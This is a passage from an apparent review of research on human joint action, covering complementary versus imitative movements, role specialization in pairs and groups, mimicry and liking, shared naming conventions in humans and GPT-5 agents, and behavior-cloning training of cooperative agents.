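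Another method measures what the body is preparing to do. A magnetic pulse to the motor cortex makes a hand muscle twitch, and the twitch is larger if the brain has been readying that muscle. In experiments that Sartori and Betti review, people sat still and watched an actor pour coffee. At first, the twitches matched the grip she was using. When she began to reach towards a cup that was too far away for her but close to the viewer, the twitches shifted to match the grip the viewer would need to pass it. The viewers were evidently preparing a complementary action, although nobody had asked them to help or even to imagine helping. This doesn't show that they would have passed the cup.

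The strongest causal evidence comes from the avatar experiments. Dampening the left anterior intraparietal sulcus, a small parietal region, worsened people's timing only when they had to complement the avatar. Stimulating the ventral premotor area, a nearby part of the system, had no such effect. Dampening the parietal region also didn't detectably change how much people's hands drifted towards the avatar's movement. The region is more likely to help people fit two different movements together than to hold back imitation, because weakening that restraint should have increased the drift. But the two experiments had only 14 and 12 participants, so a modest change in drift could have gone unnoticed.

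None of these experiments let people choose which part of a task to take. Either the instructions fixed the correct action or people only watched. The results are evidence about how people prepare and time a complementary action, and a delay of a few dozen milliseconds could matter when two people are passing a hot pan. The experiments can't show how people decide who chops the vegetables and who washes up, or whether a pair does better when each person specializes.

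### Two separate actions or one plan for the pair?

Two main accounts try to explain how people complement each other. On the *inhibition account*, seeing an action automatically prompts people to copy it, and they suppress this response in order to do something different. On the *pair-plan account*, people start with a plan that covers both partners' actions and use it to predict what the other will do. The partner's action then prompts their own next step in the plan.

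The reversed reaction times and the melody experiments contradict the simplest version of the inhibition account, which predicts that acting differently from a partner always hurts performance. But Ocampo and colleagues suggest that people in a complementary task may suppress imitation continuously, not just in response to each action. They would then be slow to make the same movement as their partner even when it was correct. This version can explain the reversals without a plan for the pair. It has more trouble explaining the melody experiment, where people did worse because the partner played the wrong *note*.

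The pair-plan account leaves open how much such a plan contains. Marschner (2025) distinguishes three possibilities in the doctoral thesis *Acting in the We-Mode*. The first is the minimal plan that Knoblich and colleagues describe ("I walk forwards, and the other end has to move"). In a parallel plan, each person represents both parts separately ("I walk forwards and you walk backwards"). In a relational plan, each person represents how the parts fit together ("we keep the table moving through the door, with you in front"). Only the relational plan directly specifies how one contribution depends on the other.

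One sign of a relational plan would be that a shared goal changes what people notice about a partner. Schmitz and colleagues had people take turns with a virtual partner to colour circles on a screen. People are normally slower to respond at a place where someone else has just acted, and this delay was 31 milliseconds when they had an individual goal. It fell to 9 milliseconds when the goal was to make green by adding blue to the partner's yellow, mainly because people became slower to respond at the other circle, as if their attention had stayed where the partner acted.

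However, the circle also flashed green when the two colours combined. In a second experiment, Schmitz and colleagues kept the flash but didn't mention a joint goal, and the delay still fell, from 38 to 27 milliseconds. The drop was smaller than in the first experiment, but not significantly so. In a third experiment, they kept the goal and removed the flash, and the delay again differed between the joint and individual conditions. A shared goal therefore seems to affect attention, though the flash probably contributed to the first result. Ten of the 52 people recruited for the third experiment misidentified the joint goal when asked, which suggests that announcing a goal doesn't ensure people adopt it.

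*Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?* (Marschner, Knoblich and Dignath, 2026) tested more directly how a shared goal affects imitation. A virtual partner chose the higher or lower of two cards, and the participant then chose from another two. Some participants had a rule for their own choice, such as always taking the lower card after the partner took the higher one. Others had to complement the partner's choice so that the two cards produced a joint outcome. If a joint goal leads people to plan for the pair, it should have weakened their tendency to choose the same way as the partner.

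The kind of goal had little influence. Imitation effects appeared in both groups, in this experiment and in a second one with line drawings. The analysis of the card experiment included 192 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.42 standard deviations between the effects of the two kinds of goal. The experiment could have missed a smaller benefit from a joint goal, but if the benefit were always that small, the removal of interference in the melody experiments would be surprising.

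Marschner's thesis, which includes these experiments, concludes that people can represent the relation between two contributions but don't by default, because it takes effort. In another of its studies, people learned what their actions produced together with a partner, and the relation between the two contributions affected their learning. The thesis's conclusion fits the conflicting results better than either account alone. A melody gives people a reason to track their partner, because each note has to follow from the last. In the card task, people may have been able to turn the joint goal into a simple rule about their own card and ignore how the two choices fitted together.

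## Do pairs do better when each person takes a different role?

In the imitation experiments, researchers told people which action to perform. When pairs decide for themselves who does what, some settle into different roles and outperform their members working alone. Others gain nothing from working together, or do worse.

In *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams*, Reed and Peshkin (2008) asked people to turn a two-handled crank to a target as quickly as they could, either alone or with a partner. Partners could coordinate only through the forces they felt. Pairs reached the target faster than individuals, even though partners thought they were getting in each other's way.

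Reed and Peshkin recorded the force each partner applied. Both handles turn the same crank, so its acceleration depends on the sum of the two forces. For example, early in a movement one partner might push towards the target with 12 newtons while the other pushes back with 2. The total is 10 newtons, so the first partner supplies 120% of the accelerating force and the second supplies −20%. Later, the total force must reverse to stop the crank at the target. If the first partner pushes back with 1 newton and the second with 9, the second supplies 90% of the braking force.

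In many pairs, one partner accelerated the crank and the other braked it. Partners also kept pushing against each other when the crank was still. Reed and Peshkin compare this to a person tensing opposing muscles to stiffen an arm, although the pairs couldn't effectively resist brief disturbances.

The pairs' advantage could come from having two arms on the crank instead of one, rather than from their roles. Takai, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Role specialization enables superior task performance by human dyads than individuals*, note that pairs tend to outperform individuals at tasks that one person can do with one hand, and that the extra arm could explain this.

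### A machine that played one role

If one partner accelerates the crank and the other brakes it, a machine that accelerates it should leave a person free to brake. Reed and Peshkin tested this by pairing people with a robot that replayed a person's accelerating force. People didn't specialize or gain the speed advantage that human pairs had, even when they believed they were working with another person.

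Reed, Patton and Peshkin (2007) had already reported in *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction* that, contrary to their expectations, people didn't take the complementary role with such a robot. They concluded that partners negotiate their roles very subtly.

The result is surprising if people find their role by learning the best response to their partner, because a recording is more predictable than a person and should be easier to complement. One explanation is that roles emerge only when both partners adjust. When someone brakes slightly early, a human partner can start leaving the braking to them, which gives them a reason to do more of it. The robot applied the same force whatever the person did, so it never left more of the braking to someone who started braking early.

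A recording can't adjust to someone who starts late, and a force that suited one partner may be too strong or too weak for another. The design doesn't separate these problems from the lack of negotiation, so any of them could explain the result. It also doesn't show whether people would accelerate the crank for a robot that brakes.

Allen, Rogers and Short (2025) describe another result from this work in *Haptic Communication in Human-Human and Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*. People who wrongly believed that the robot was human finished sooner than people who knew it was a robot, even though they hadn't specialized. Something other than roles can therefore affect how fast people work with a partner, so specialization may not explain the whole gain in human pairs.

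A robot that responds to its partner can do better, at least on another task. In *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements* (Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues, 2017), people followed a randomly moving target with one hand. On some trials, a virtual elastic band connected that hand to a partner's. Both partners tracked the target more accurately when connected, even the one who was better at the task.

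Takagi and colleagues compared four explanations in simulation. If the band merely pulled the two hands together, the weaker partner improved but the stronger one didn't. If each person followed whichever hand was nearer the target, or aimed for a weighted average of the target and the partner's hand, both got worse. Both improved only in the model where each person uses the pull of the band to infer where the partner is trying to go, then combines this with their own view of the target.

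The researchers then built a robot that worked this way and tested it with 12 people. The participants improved whether the robot tracked the target better than, as well as or worse than the average person, and their gains were similar to those with human partners. The experiment shows that a responsive robot can replace a human partner in this task. But both partners do the same job and benefit by pooling information, so it doesn't show that a robot can lead a person to take a complementary role.

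Responding to forces isn't enough for a robot to feel like a good partner. Allen and colleagues had 34 people move a board along a set route with a human partner and with a robot. One partner led and the other followed without knowing the route. People who led rated how smoothly they worked together at 4.3 out of 5 with a human follower, but only 2.6 with a robot that moved in response to the forces on its arm. The gap was smaller for people who followed, who gave ratings of 3.7 with a human leader and 3.3 with a robot that carried out a planned route. These ratings don't measure performance, and in human pairs they didn't correlate with how long the task took. Still, the robot that reacted to its partner got lower ratings than the one that followed a plan, which suggests that how a robot responds matters.

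### Carrying a beam

Takai and colleagues compared pairs with individuals who used both hands, so the pairs didn't have the advantage of an extra arm. Participants held robotic handles attached to the two ends of a virtual beam and moved it forwards while keeping it as level as possible. Each pair continued until it had 40 successful trials. Partners wore headphones and were separated by a wall. The researchers also told them that they were doing different experiments and should ignore each other, so any roles emerged without the partners knowing they were cooperating.

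In the symmetric version, the beam turned about its centre. In the asymmetric version, it turned about a hidden point to its left, 9 metres from the left handle and 10 metres from the right. The two versions looked identical on the screen.

A little arithmetic shows how this changes the task. Let *L* and *R* be the forward forces at the left and right handles. To keep the beam perfectly level, their turning effects must cancel. With the pivot in the centre, this happens when *L* = *R*, so both partners should push equally. With the pivot on the left, it happens when

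9*L* + 10*R* = 0, or *R* = −0.9*L*.

If the left partner pushes forwards with 10 newtons, the right partner has to resist with 9, leaving 1 newton to move the beam forwards. Partners therefore do better by applying matching forces to the symmetric beam and opposite forces to the asymmetric one.

The pairs gradually found the second solution. With the asymmetric beam, the left partner came to lead and push harder. These pairs tilted the beam less than individuals did in their last five successful trials, though there had been no difference in the first five. With the symmetric beam, no consistent roles emerged, and the pairs tilted it more than individuals did both early and late. They also succeeded less often.

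| Who moved the beam | Successful trials, asymmetric beam | Successful trials, symmetric beam |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 95% | about 51% |
| Individuals using both hands | about 92% | about 84% |

The differences in tilt were large compared with how much they varied between people. Dividing the reported *t* statistics by the square root of the sample size gives an advantage for pairs of about 1.1 standard deviations in the late asymmetric trials, and a disadvantage of 1.5 in the early symmetric trials and 1.3 in the late ones. But only eight pairs took part, and the tests appear to use seven. Each person's score was the pair's result minus their own solo result, so the two members of a pair don't provide independent evidence. With the asymmetric beam, pairs did better only on tilt. They were no faster than individuals and needed about as many trials.

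More specialized pairs kept the asymmetric beam more level. Among pairs, the distance by which one hand led the other accounted for 78% of the variation in tilt. Among individuals using both hands, who also learned to let the left hand lead, it accounted for 87%. Specialization went with better performance for both pairs and individuals, so it does not explain why pairs did better than individuals.

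Takai and colleagues suggest an explanation. A person working alone finds it hard to make their two hands do different things, because movements of one hand tend to affect the other. Two people don't have this problem, but reaction times and small errors make it hard to match each other's movements exactly. If this is right, a partner helps when the task can be divided and hurts when it requires close synchrony.

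The paper makes the stronger claim that pairs beat individuals only when roles emerge. The tracking experiment by Takagi and colleagues is a counterexample, since both partners improved while doing the same job. Takai and colleagues also review earlier work in which pairs were no better than individuals at swinging a pendulum and, in several studies, about as good as individuals at holding an object steady against gravity.

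### Dividing a search

Partners who aren't physically connected can also divide work, but it's easy to overestimate how much this helps. Two people searching a screen for a target will find it sooner than one person would, even without coordinating, as long as they don't check the items in the same order.

| How they search | Average time if there is a target | Time if there is no target |
|---|---|---|
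| One person | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Two people, both in the same order | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Two people, each in their own random order | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Two people, half the screen each | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |

When there is a target, most of the gain over one person comes from having a second person search in a different order, and dividing the screen saves only 5 more seconds. When there is no target, only dividing the screen helps. Researchers therefore need to compare pairs with two independent searchers as well as with one person. *Performance similarities predict collective benefits in dyadic and triadic joint visual search* describes a way to do this. The method picks one trial at random from each person's solo results, keeps the faster one, and repeats this 1,000 times to estimate how fast the pair would be if each person ignored the other.

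In *Coordinating cognition*, Brennan, Chen and colleagues (2008) had pairs of people in separate locations search for an O among Qs. In one condition, a marker on the screen showed each person where their partner was looking. These pairs were about twice as fast as individuals, which matches the table's result for an even division of the search.

Letting the pairs talk as well made them slower. According to *Coordinating cognition*, people could divide the work using the gaze marker alone, and speaking had substantial drawbacks. Agreeing on who searches where takes time, and in a task that lasts seconds, that can use up part of the time saved by dividing the work.

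Verbal agreement is more useful when people can't see what their partners are doing. In *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems*, Nalepka, Patil and colleagues (2025) review experiments in which teams of three or four searched a large virtual desert for moving targets, sometimes in fog. The teams had to rely on speech, on map displays or on an operator who could see the whole map. Successful teams divided the area equally, but this doesn't show how much the division helped, because good teams may have been better at dividing it.

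### Guessing a number together

The value of different roles can also depend on how many people share a task. In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011), groups of 2 to 17 students tried to reach a secret total between 51 and 100. Each person entered a number from 0 to 50 without communicating. The computer then told everyone whether the sum was too high or too low, and in half the games by how much. They adjusted their numbers and tried again.

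Suppose a group of 17 people learns that the total of their numbers is 17 too low. If everyone adds 17, the total rises by 289. The group succeeds if everyone adds 1, or if one person adds 17 while the others keep their numbers. The second solution makes the total easier for that one person to control because nobody else changes it.

Members of large groups moved toward different roles. Some kept adjusting their numbers while others reacted little or not at all, and individuals became more consistent from round to round. In groups of ten or more, games ended sooner when members differed more in how strongly they reacted (β = −0.395, p = 0.012). In groups of two or three, members became more alike over the games, and their differences didn't predict how quickly they finished.

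This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only four groups had ten or more members. The p-value matches what a correlation across 40 independent games would give, but each group played ten of those games. The large groups were also still slower despite their roles, needing about 11 rounds on average when the computer told them how far off they were, compared with 4.3 for the small groups. Different roles may have reduced the disadvantage of having so many people without removing it.

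Trying to complement the others could also backfire. In every large group, at least one person reported changing their number in the wrong direction near the end, to compensate for an overreaction they expected from everyone else. Roberts and Goldstone found that the groups would have finished sooner if nobody had done this.

Their simulations show that agents can take different roles while following the same policy. In the best simulation, each agent chose the size of its reaction at random, kept it while the feedback pointed in the same direction, and tended to reduce it when the direction changed. Because these choices were random, some agents reacted more strongly than others. When the feedback was only "too high" or "too low", the simulated groups took 10.3 rounds on average, close to the human average of 10.5.

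### Herding virtual sheep

Dividing a task can also stop pairs from finding a better solution. In *Herd Those Sheep* (Nalepka, Kallen and colleagues, 2017), two people had to keep a small herd of virtual sheep in the middle of a field. The sheep wandered at random and ran away from the markers, which the players each moved by hand. At first, every pair divided the field. Each player mainly chased the sheep on their own side, usually the one that had strayed farthest.

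Patil, Nalepka and colleagues (2020), in *Hopf Bifurcations in Complex Multiagent Activity*, explain that this works well with fewer than four sheep. With four to seven, a new sheep tends to escape while a player is retrieving the previous one. Many pairs never solved the harder versions in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. In a typical version, solving the task meant containing the whole herd for 70% of a one-minute trial.

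The pairs who succeeded with larger herds discovered another strategy, often suddenly. Once the sheep were close together, both players swept back and forth around the herd, each on their own side, forming a moving barrier that pushed all the sheep inwards. The players tended to move in step or in exact opposition, and either pattern worked as long as both moved fast enough.

These pairs improved by becoming more alike. At first, the players chased different sheep with largely unrelated movements, but later both made the same rhythmic movement. They still covered different sides of the field, so both strategies were partly complementary. They also switched between the strategies, chasing scattered sheep separately before containing them together. If a sheep escaped from the group, one player could circle the whole herd while the other fetched it.

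The best strategy also depended on how the players moved. In *Task dynamics define the contextual emergence of human corralling behaviors*, Nalepka, Silva and colleagues (2021) had people walk around a large virtual field instead of moving a marker across a tabletop. As the sheep became faster, pairs were more likely to succeed by circling the herd in one direction than by sweeping back and forth. Simulated players that followed a single rule produced either pattern, depending on how fast the researchers let them move.

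### An artificial partner for herding

The researchers turned what they had learned from human pairs into an artificial partner. When the sheep are scattered, it considers only those closer to itself than to the other player, and then chooses sheep *j* to make

‖*xⱼ* + *vⱼ*Δ*t*‖

as large as possible. Here *xⱼ* is the sheep's position relative to the centre, *vⱼ* is its velocity and Δ*t* is how far ahead the agent looks. In words, the agent goes after the sheep on its side that is, or soon will be, farthest from the centre. If both players follow this rule, they never chase the same sheep, because each sheep is closer to one of them. This is a case where policy copying produces complementary actions, since the players' positions break the symmetry.

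When the sheep are close enough to the centre, the agent starts to sweep back and forth. Its equations of motion include a damping term, which normally makes it settle behind its chosen sheep. The sign of this term then reverses, which makes the agent swing around the herd instead. Another term links its rhythm to the other player's, so the two can move in step or in opposition, as two people do.

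In *Human social motor solutions for human-machine interaction in dynamical task contexts* (Nalepka, Lamb and colleagues, 2019), pairs of one person and this agent performed as well as human pairs. Most people didn't realize that their partner was artificial. According to the 2025 review, 63% thought it was human, and novices did about as well with the agent as with a human expert. In *A bio-inspired artificial agent to complete a herding task* (2016), 12 out of 18 people thought an earlier version was human.

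In *Employing Models of Human Social Motor Behavior for Artificial Agent* (Rigoli, Nalepka and colleagues, 2020), the agent also trained novices about as effectively as a human expert did. A later experiment in the 2025 review tested whether the benefit lasted once the agent was gone. People who had trained with the agent worked with each other on new herding tasks and did at least as well as people who had trained with an expert.

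The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that this agent succeeded where the crank robot failed because it responds to its partner. Herders could see the field and each other's markers, while people at the crank could only feel a force. The agent also had a good solution built in from the start, so people could have learned by watching it.

Other herding agents responded to what was happening but were still poor partners. The 2025 review describes agents trained by reinforcement learning that outperformed people in simulation but, when paired with people, did significantly worse than human experts or the hand-designed agent. In another experiment, researchers gave learning agents humanlike movements and trained them only to choose which sheep to chase. Agents trained with copies of themselves made choices that didn't fit their human partners' choices. Training with the hand-designed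 herder instead improved the fit with novices. An agent can apparently learn an effective way to divide the field that people don't share.

### Do the roles cause the improvement?

In most of these experiments, people chose their own roles, so pairs that specialized may also have differed in other ways. Skilled partners could find it easier both to turn a crank quickly and to divide the movement between them. Longer practice could also improve a pair's performance and settle its roles, without one causing the other.

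With the crank robot, the specialization and the speed advantage both disappeared, as we would expect if specialization makes pairs faster. But the robot also couldn't adapt as a human partner can, and that alone could have slowed people down. In the beam experiment, moving the pivot made roles more likely but also changed which forces keep the beam level, so comparing the two conditions doesn't show whether pairs that specialize do better than pairs that don't on the same beam.

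An earlier experiment by Takai's group comes closer to showing whether roles help. When the researchers switched off the forces that partners felt through the handles of the asymmetric beam, no roles emerged and the beam tilted more. Since the beam was the same, this suggests that partners use touch to find a better way to divide the task. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of roles from the other uses of touch, such as sensing how the beam is moving.

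Assigning the roles would be a more direct test. Takai and colleagues describe an experiment by van Oosterhout and co-workers in which one arm controlled an object's vertical movement and the other its horizontal movement. Two people did this better than one person using both arms. Because the division was the same in both cases, the result shows that two people carry out separate roles better than one person does, but not whether a pair does better with separate roles than without them.

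Assigned roles can also make a pair worse. *Reciprocal information flow and role distribution support joint action coordination* compares pairs with and without assigned roles when information could flow both ways. On the trials that were harder to coordinate, the pairs without assigned roles were better synchronized (p = 0.007), possibly because a fixed role discourages partners from adjusting to each other, which they need to do when neither can predict the other's timing exactly. The comparison is between two small experiments, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

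## When does matching a partner help?

Some parts of a shared task require partners to do the same thing, such as lifting a table at the same moment. But matching might also help when the task doesn't require it. A partner who copies could be easier to predict and more likable, and two people who share words and customs have less to explain to each other. The evidence is most convincing for this last benefit.

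### Is a partner who copies easier to predict?

If your partner repeats whatever you do, you know what they will do next. In an experiment Pfister and co-workers reported in 2013, a leader pressed a button for a short or long time, and a follower then made the same kind of press or the opposite kind. Leaders started their presses sooner when the follower was going to copy them. The team concluded that leaders anticipate the follower's response, and that expecting a matching one makes their own action easier to start.

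Lelonkiewicz and Gambi (2016), in *Spontaneous adaptation explains why people act faster when being imitated*, proposed a simpler explanation for why leaders act faster when they are copied. Followers are quicker to copy a press than to make the opposite one, so leaders who were copied had quicker partners. These leaders may simply have adapted to their partners' pace.

In a first experiment with 24 people, a divider, earplugs and headphones stopped leaders from seeing or hearing the follower. Leaders still knew whether the follower would copy them, but this no longer made a significant difference to their speed. In a second experiment, 48 people could see each other, but followers had to wait for a tone before copying, while those doing the opposite got an early cue telling them which press to make. This made copying the slower response, and leaders became slower when their partner copied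 them.

| Average response time (milliseconds) | Follower copies | Follower does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: followers | 318 | 459 |
| Experiment 1: leaders, who can't see or hear them | 434 | 441 |
| Experiment 2: followers, with copying delayed | 654 | 298 |
| Experiment 2: leaders, who can see them | 470 | 450 |

Anticipation may have played a part in the first experiment, where leaders making short presses were 15 milliseconds faster when copied, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The reversal in the second experiment is harder to explain by anticipation, because leaders were faster with the quicker partner even though that partner was doing the opposite. The effect was small, with a 356-millisecond difference between followers changing the leaders' times by only 20 milliseconds.

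A partner can also be predictable without copying. *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated* (Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton, 2023), a review of research on how people respond to being copied, describes an experiment by Catmur and Heyes in which people lifted a hand or foot and then saw a limb move on a screen. For some people, the movement on the screen followed their own every time, and for others only half the time. Those who got the reliable response enjoyed the task more, felt closer to other people and were more willing to help the researcher, whether or not the limb on the screen matched theirs. Likewise, when two people carry a table, a partner who always takes the opposite end is more useful than one who always takes the same end, and just as predictable.

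### Do people like being copied?

The best-known evidence that matching a partner helps comes from a 1999 experiment by Chartrand and Bargh. Students took turns describing photographs with a research assistant who was posing as another student. The assistant either mirrored the student's posture and mannerisms or sat in a relaxed, neutral position. The mirrored students liked the assistant more and thought the conversation had gone more smoothly.

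*Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research* (Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 results on mimicry and liking, including this one. Mimicry raised liking by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect, but the results varied widely.

Part of the variation may come from what the partner did when not mimicking. The simple average effect is about 1.0 standard deviations for the ten results that compared mimicry only with a partner who kept still or showed no expression, and about 0.6 for the seven that compared it only with a partner who moved naturally. Someone who sits motionless through a conversation can seem odd, so some of the apparent benefit of mimicry could come from people disliking stillness.

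An experiment by Trzmielewska and colleagues with 538 people supports this explanation. Interviewers mimicked the participant, sat still or behaved in one of several other ways. On a seven-point scale, the median liking was 5.86 for interviewers who mimicked, 4.79 for those who sat still, and 5.71 both for those who made unrelated natural movements and for those with no instructions about how to move. Interviewers who mimicked were liked significantly more than those who sat still, but not significantly more than either group that moved naturally. But the interviewers without instructions may have mimicked participants spontaneously, as people often do in conversation.

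Virtual reality gives researchers more control, because a computer can copy someone's movements without also smiling more or changing its tone of voice. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016), people talked to avatars that either copied their head and torso movements after a delay or made pre-recorded movements. In the first study, 50 people reported slightly more rapport with the avatars that copied them. A preregistered second study with 40 people found no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, although it had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first study.

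Wicher and colleagues count seven published studies of mimicry by virtual humans or similar agents. Three found benefits, two had mixed results and two found no benefit. They suggest that virtual humans may not yet be realistic enough, or that some of the earlier results with live partners were false positives.

Copying can also backfire because, according to the review, people tend to dislike partners they catch mimicking them. In the first virtual-reality study, 11 out of 36 people noticed when the avatars copied their movements after one second, compared with 1 out of 26 when the delay was three seconds.

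Copying someone's choices may increase liking more than copying their movements. In *How choice and motor mimicry affect affiliation* (Wicher, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2025), people chose between paintings and then watched a partner choose. In one group, some partners usually preferred the same painting as the participant but indicated it with a different movement. In the other group, some partners usually made the same pointing movement as the participant but were choosing from different paintings. Agreement about the paintings strongly increased liking, while matching movements had only a subtle effect.

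Being liked is also different from helping. *Temporal Aspects of Mimicry and Costs of Mimicry* (Hipsz, Muniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant study in which customers tipped a waitress about twice as much when she mimicked them, which mainly benefited her. In the paper's own preregistered experiment, an interviewer repeated some people's words during either the first or the last five minutes of a ten-minute online conversation. People reported lower self-esteem when the repetition came in the last five minutes. But neither group differed reliably from people whose words the interviewer didn't repeat, so the experiment doesn't show that mimicry lowers self-esteem overall.

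### Keeping in time

People seem to prefer a robot that keeps time with them, at least when keeping time is the point of the activity. In Fitter and Kuchenbecker's (2020) *Synchronicity Trumps Mischief in Rhythmic Human-Robot Social-Physical Interaction*, 20 adults played hand-clapping games with a robot. Either the person or the robot started clapping, and the other either joined in time or was deliberately uncooperative. Synchronous play was almost always more enjoyable and took less mental and physical effort. But a clapping game fails if the partners don't clap together, so we can't conclude that people would want a robot to move in time with them during other tasks, such as washing dishes.

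Cooperation can also cause synchrony. In *Work together, move together* (Scheer, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), 34 pairs did a jigsaw puzzle, either together or individually, and then jumped on trampolines facing each other. Pairs who had done the puzzle together jumped more in time, though the comparison didn't account for how well the partners already got on. Synchrony in good teams is therefore weak evidence that moving together improved their teamwork.

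### How partners settle on names

A shared convention helps most when partners refer to the same things repeatedly. Psychologists study this with tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names. At first, one partner might describe a shape as an orange thing that looks like a dinosaur. A few rounds later, "the dinosaur" is enough, because both partners remember what it refers to. Another pair might settle on a different name that works just as well. Psychologists call such an agreement a *conceptual pact*.

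Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested whether language-model agents form these pacts. They used recordings of 42 human pairs playing a game in which one person described a shape and the other had to find it among 20 on a board. The pairs took an average of 3.93 turns to find a shape in their first 20 rounds and 2.56 over the whole session. Near the end, they used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start.

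The researchers then had 45 pairs of agents play the game, all running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. The agents saw pictures of the boards and kept a record of their conversation. They found the right shape in 95% of rounds, compared with 99.8% for people, but their descriptions barely got shorter. They used about 59 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, while people used about 7.

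On average, 97.9% of an agent's turns also contained at least one expression that both partners used, which could suggest that they had agreed on names.

To check this, Wang and colleagues used a *shuffled-partner control*. They matched a round from one pair with a round in which a different pair described the same shape at a similar point in their session. They then measured the overlap between speakers from the two pairs, as if they had been talking to each other. Both speakers had practice describing the shape but no history together, so any overlap had to come from something other than an agreement between them.

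Shuffling partners made no detectable difference to the agents, whose overlap was 98.2% with partners they had never interacted with. Among people, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were about seven times higher in real pairs than in shuffled ones, and the 21 shuffled pairs had only 14 shared expressions in total. People had developed names that depended on their partner, while the agents mostly used words that any copy of the model would use.

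This measure can hardly detect an effect of history in the agents, because a long description almost always repeats something the partner has said. A second measure, the frequency of shared expressions, differed modestly between real and shuffled agents in the middle rounds. The agents also had fewer chances to form pacts. Their sessions ended if one of them gave away the answer, so they referred to each shape 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. However, people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention of a shape, when the agents had shortened theirs only slightly.

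Two copies of one model are an extreme case of policy copying, since they choose their words by the same rule. That helps them understand each other without agreeing on anything first, but a person doesn't follow the model's rule. With a person, an agent would save more effort by adopting the names the two had already used. The study didn't pair people with agents, so it can't show how well GPT-5 would do this.

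### When less synchrony goes with better work

Wallot, Mitkidis and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Synchrony*, used a similar control to study movement. They gave 37 pairs of students ten minutes at a time to build LEGO cars that looked good and rolled a long way. Each pair built one car however they liked, one by taking turns giving an instruction that the partner carried out, and two with one person as designer and the other as assistant, swapping roles in between. Sensors on both wrists recorded how synchronized their hand movements were.

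Greater synchrony was associated with cars that had fewer pieces and looked worse to nine independent judges, but it didn't predict how far the cars rolled. The size of the coefficients suggests that the analysis entered synchrony as a proportion. If so, an increase of ten percentage points was associated with about seven fewer pieces and a rating 0.14 points lower on the judges' five-point scale. Pairs were least synchronized when they could work as they liked, which was also when they built the best-looking cars and had the most fun.

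The researchers also compared real partners with shuffled ones, matching each person's movements with those of someone from another pair that had worked in the same way. Real partners were more synchronized than shuffled ones when they worked freely or as designer and assistant, so they were responding to each other and not just doing similar work. When they took turns, real partners were slightly less synchronized than shuffled ones, because one waited while the other built.

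Synchrony also related differently to how people felt than to what they made. When one person was the designer, pairs that were more synchronized on one of the two measures rated their cooperation higher, even though more synchronized pairs tended to make worse cars. When pairs worked freely, the more synchronized ones had less fun and rated their cooperation lower.

These are correlations, so synchrony may not have caused the worse results. Pairs that were more synchronized also found the task harder, so difficulty could explain both the synchrony and the worse results. The measure combined all four hands, so it can't separate coordination between partners from coordination between one person's own hands. Wallot and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of complementary action, but two people working separately would also score low on synchrony. They describe a similar result from Abney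 and co-workers, whose pairs built taller towers out of spaghetti and marshmallows when their body movements were less synchronized.

Partners can match in one respect and differ in another, so the benefits of shared names are compatible with these results. Two people building a car need to mean the same brick by "the long grey one", and one has to let go of a piece as the other takes hold of it. But they will get more done if one builds the chassis while the other looks for wheels. An agent can decide whether to match its partner in some respect by asking what would happen if they differed. If they would misunderstand each other or get their timing wrong, the agent should match its partner's words, pace or customs. If matching would only duplicate work that one of them can do alone, it should contribute something else.

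## What does an agent trained by imitation learn to do with a partner?

The role an agent learns in a shared task depends on whose actions the developer trains it to imitate, and the demonstrator doesn't have to be its partner.

Behavior cloning adjusts θ, the numbers that define the agent's policy π, to minimize

L(θ) = −(1/*B*) Σ ln π(*a* | *o*; θ), summed over every moment in *B* recordings.

Here *a* is the demonstrator's action at one moment, and *o* is everything the demonstrator had observed up to then. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the demonstrator's actions. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) used this formula in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* to train agents that follow instructions in a virtual playroom.

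### One step of training

Suppose a computer records Ana and Ben playing a cooking game. While Ana carries an onion to the pot, Ben goes to get a plate. A developer uses Ben's choice as a training example.

| Action | Probability before the step | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Get a plate | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Get an onion | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Wait | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Before the training step, the loss at this moment is −ln 0.20 ≈ 1.61. The policy computes a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. The step raises the score for getting a plate by 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and lowers the other two scores by their probabilities, 0.50 and 0.30. The loss falls to 0.78. Real training takes much smaller steps and averages them over many moments.

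The calculation doesn't include whether the soup was any good or what Ana did next. It includes Ana only as part of what Ben observed. If getting a plate was a mistake, the agent still learns to do it.

Over many recordings, the loss is lowest when the policy takes each action as often as the demonstrators did in the same situation. If players in Ben's situation got a plate 70 times out of 100, the best-fitting policy gets one with probability 0.7.

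### Whose actions does the agent copy?

If the developer instead trains an agent on Ana's actions from the same recording, it learns to carry onions. When it plays with Ana, they both carry onions and nobody gets a plate. The agent trained on Ben's actions also learned by imitation, but it complements Ana because it gets the plate she needs.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains a language model on the user's side of real conversations with AI assistants. Given a general description of what the user wants and the conversation so far, the model predicts the user's next message or that the user will stop. It can therefore simulate users for testing assistants, but if someone asked it for help, it would respond like another user asking for help.

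In DeepMind's recordings, one person, the setter, gave an instruction such as to put a toy on the bed, and another, the solver, carried it out. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), DeepMind trained an agent called MIA on the solvers' actions only, so MIA learned to follow the setter's instructions rather than copy what the setter was doing. People who gave MIA instructions judged it successful over 70% of the time, which was 75% of the rate for human solvers.

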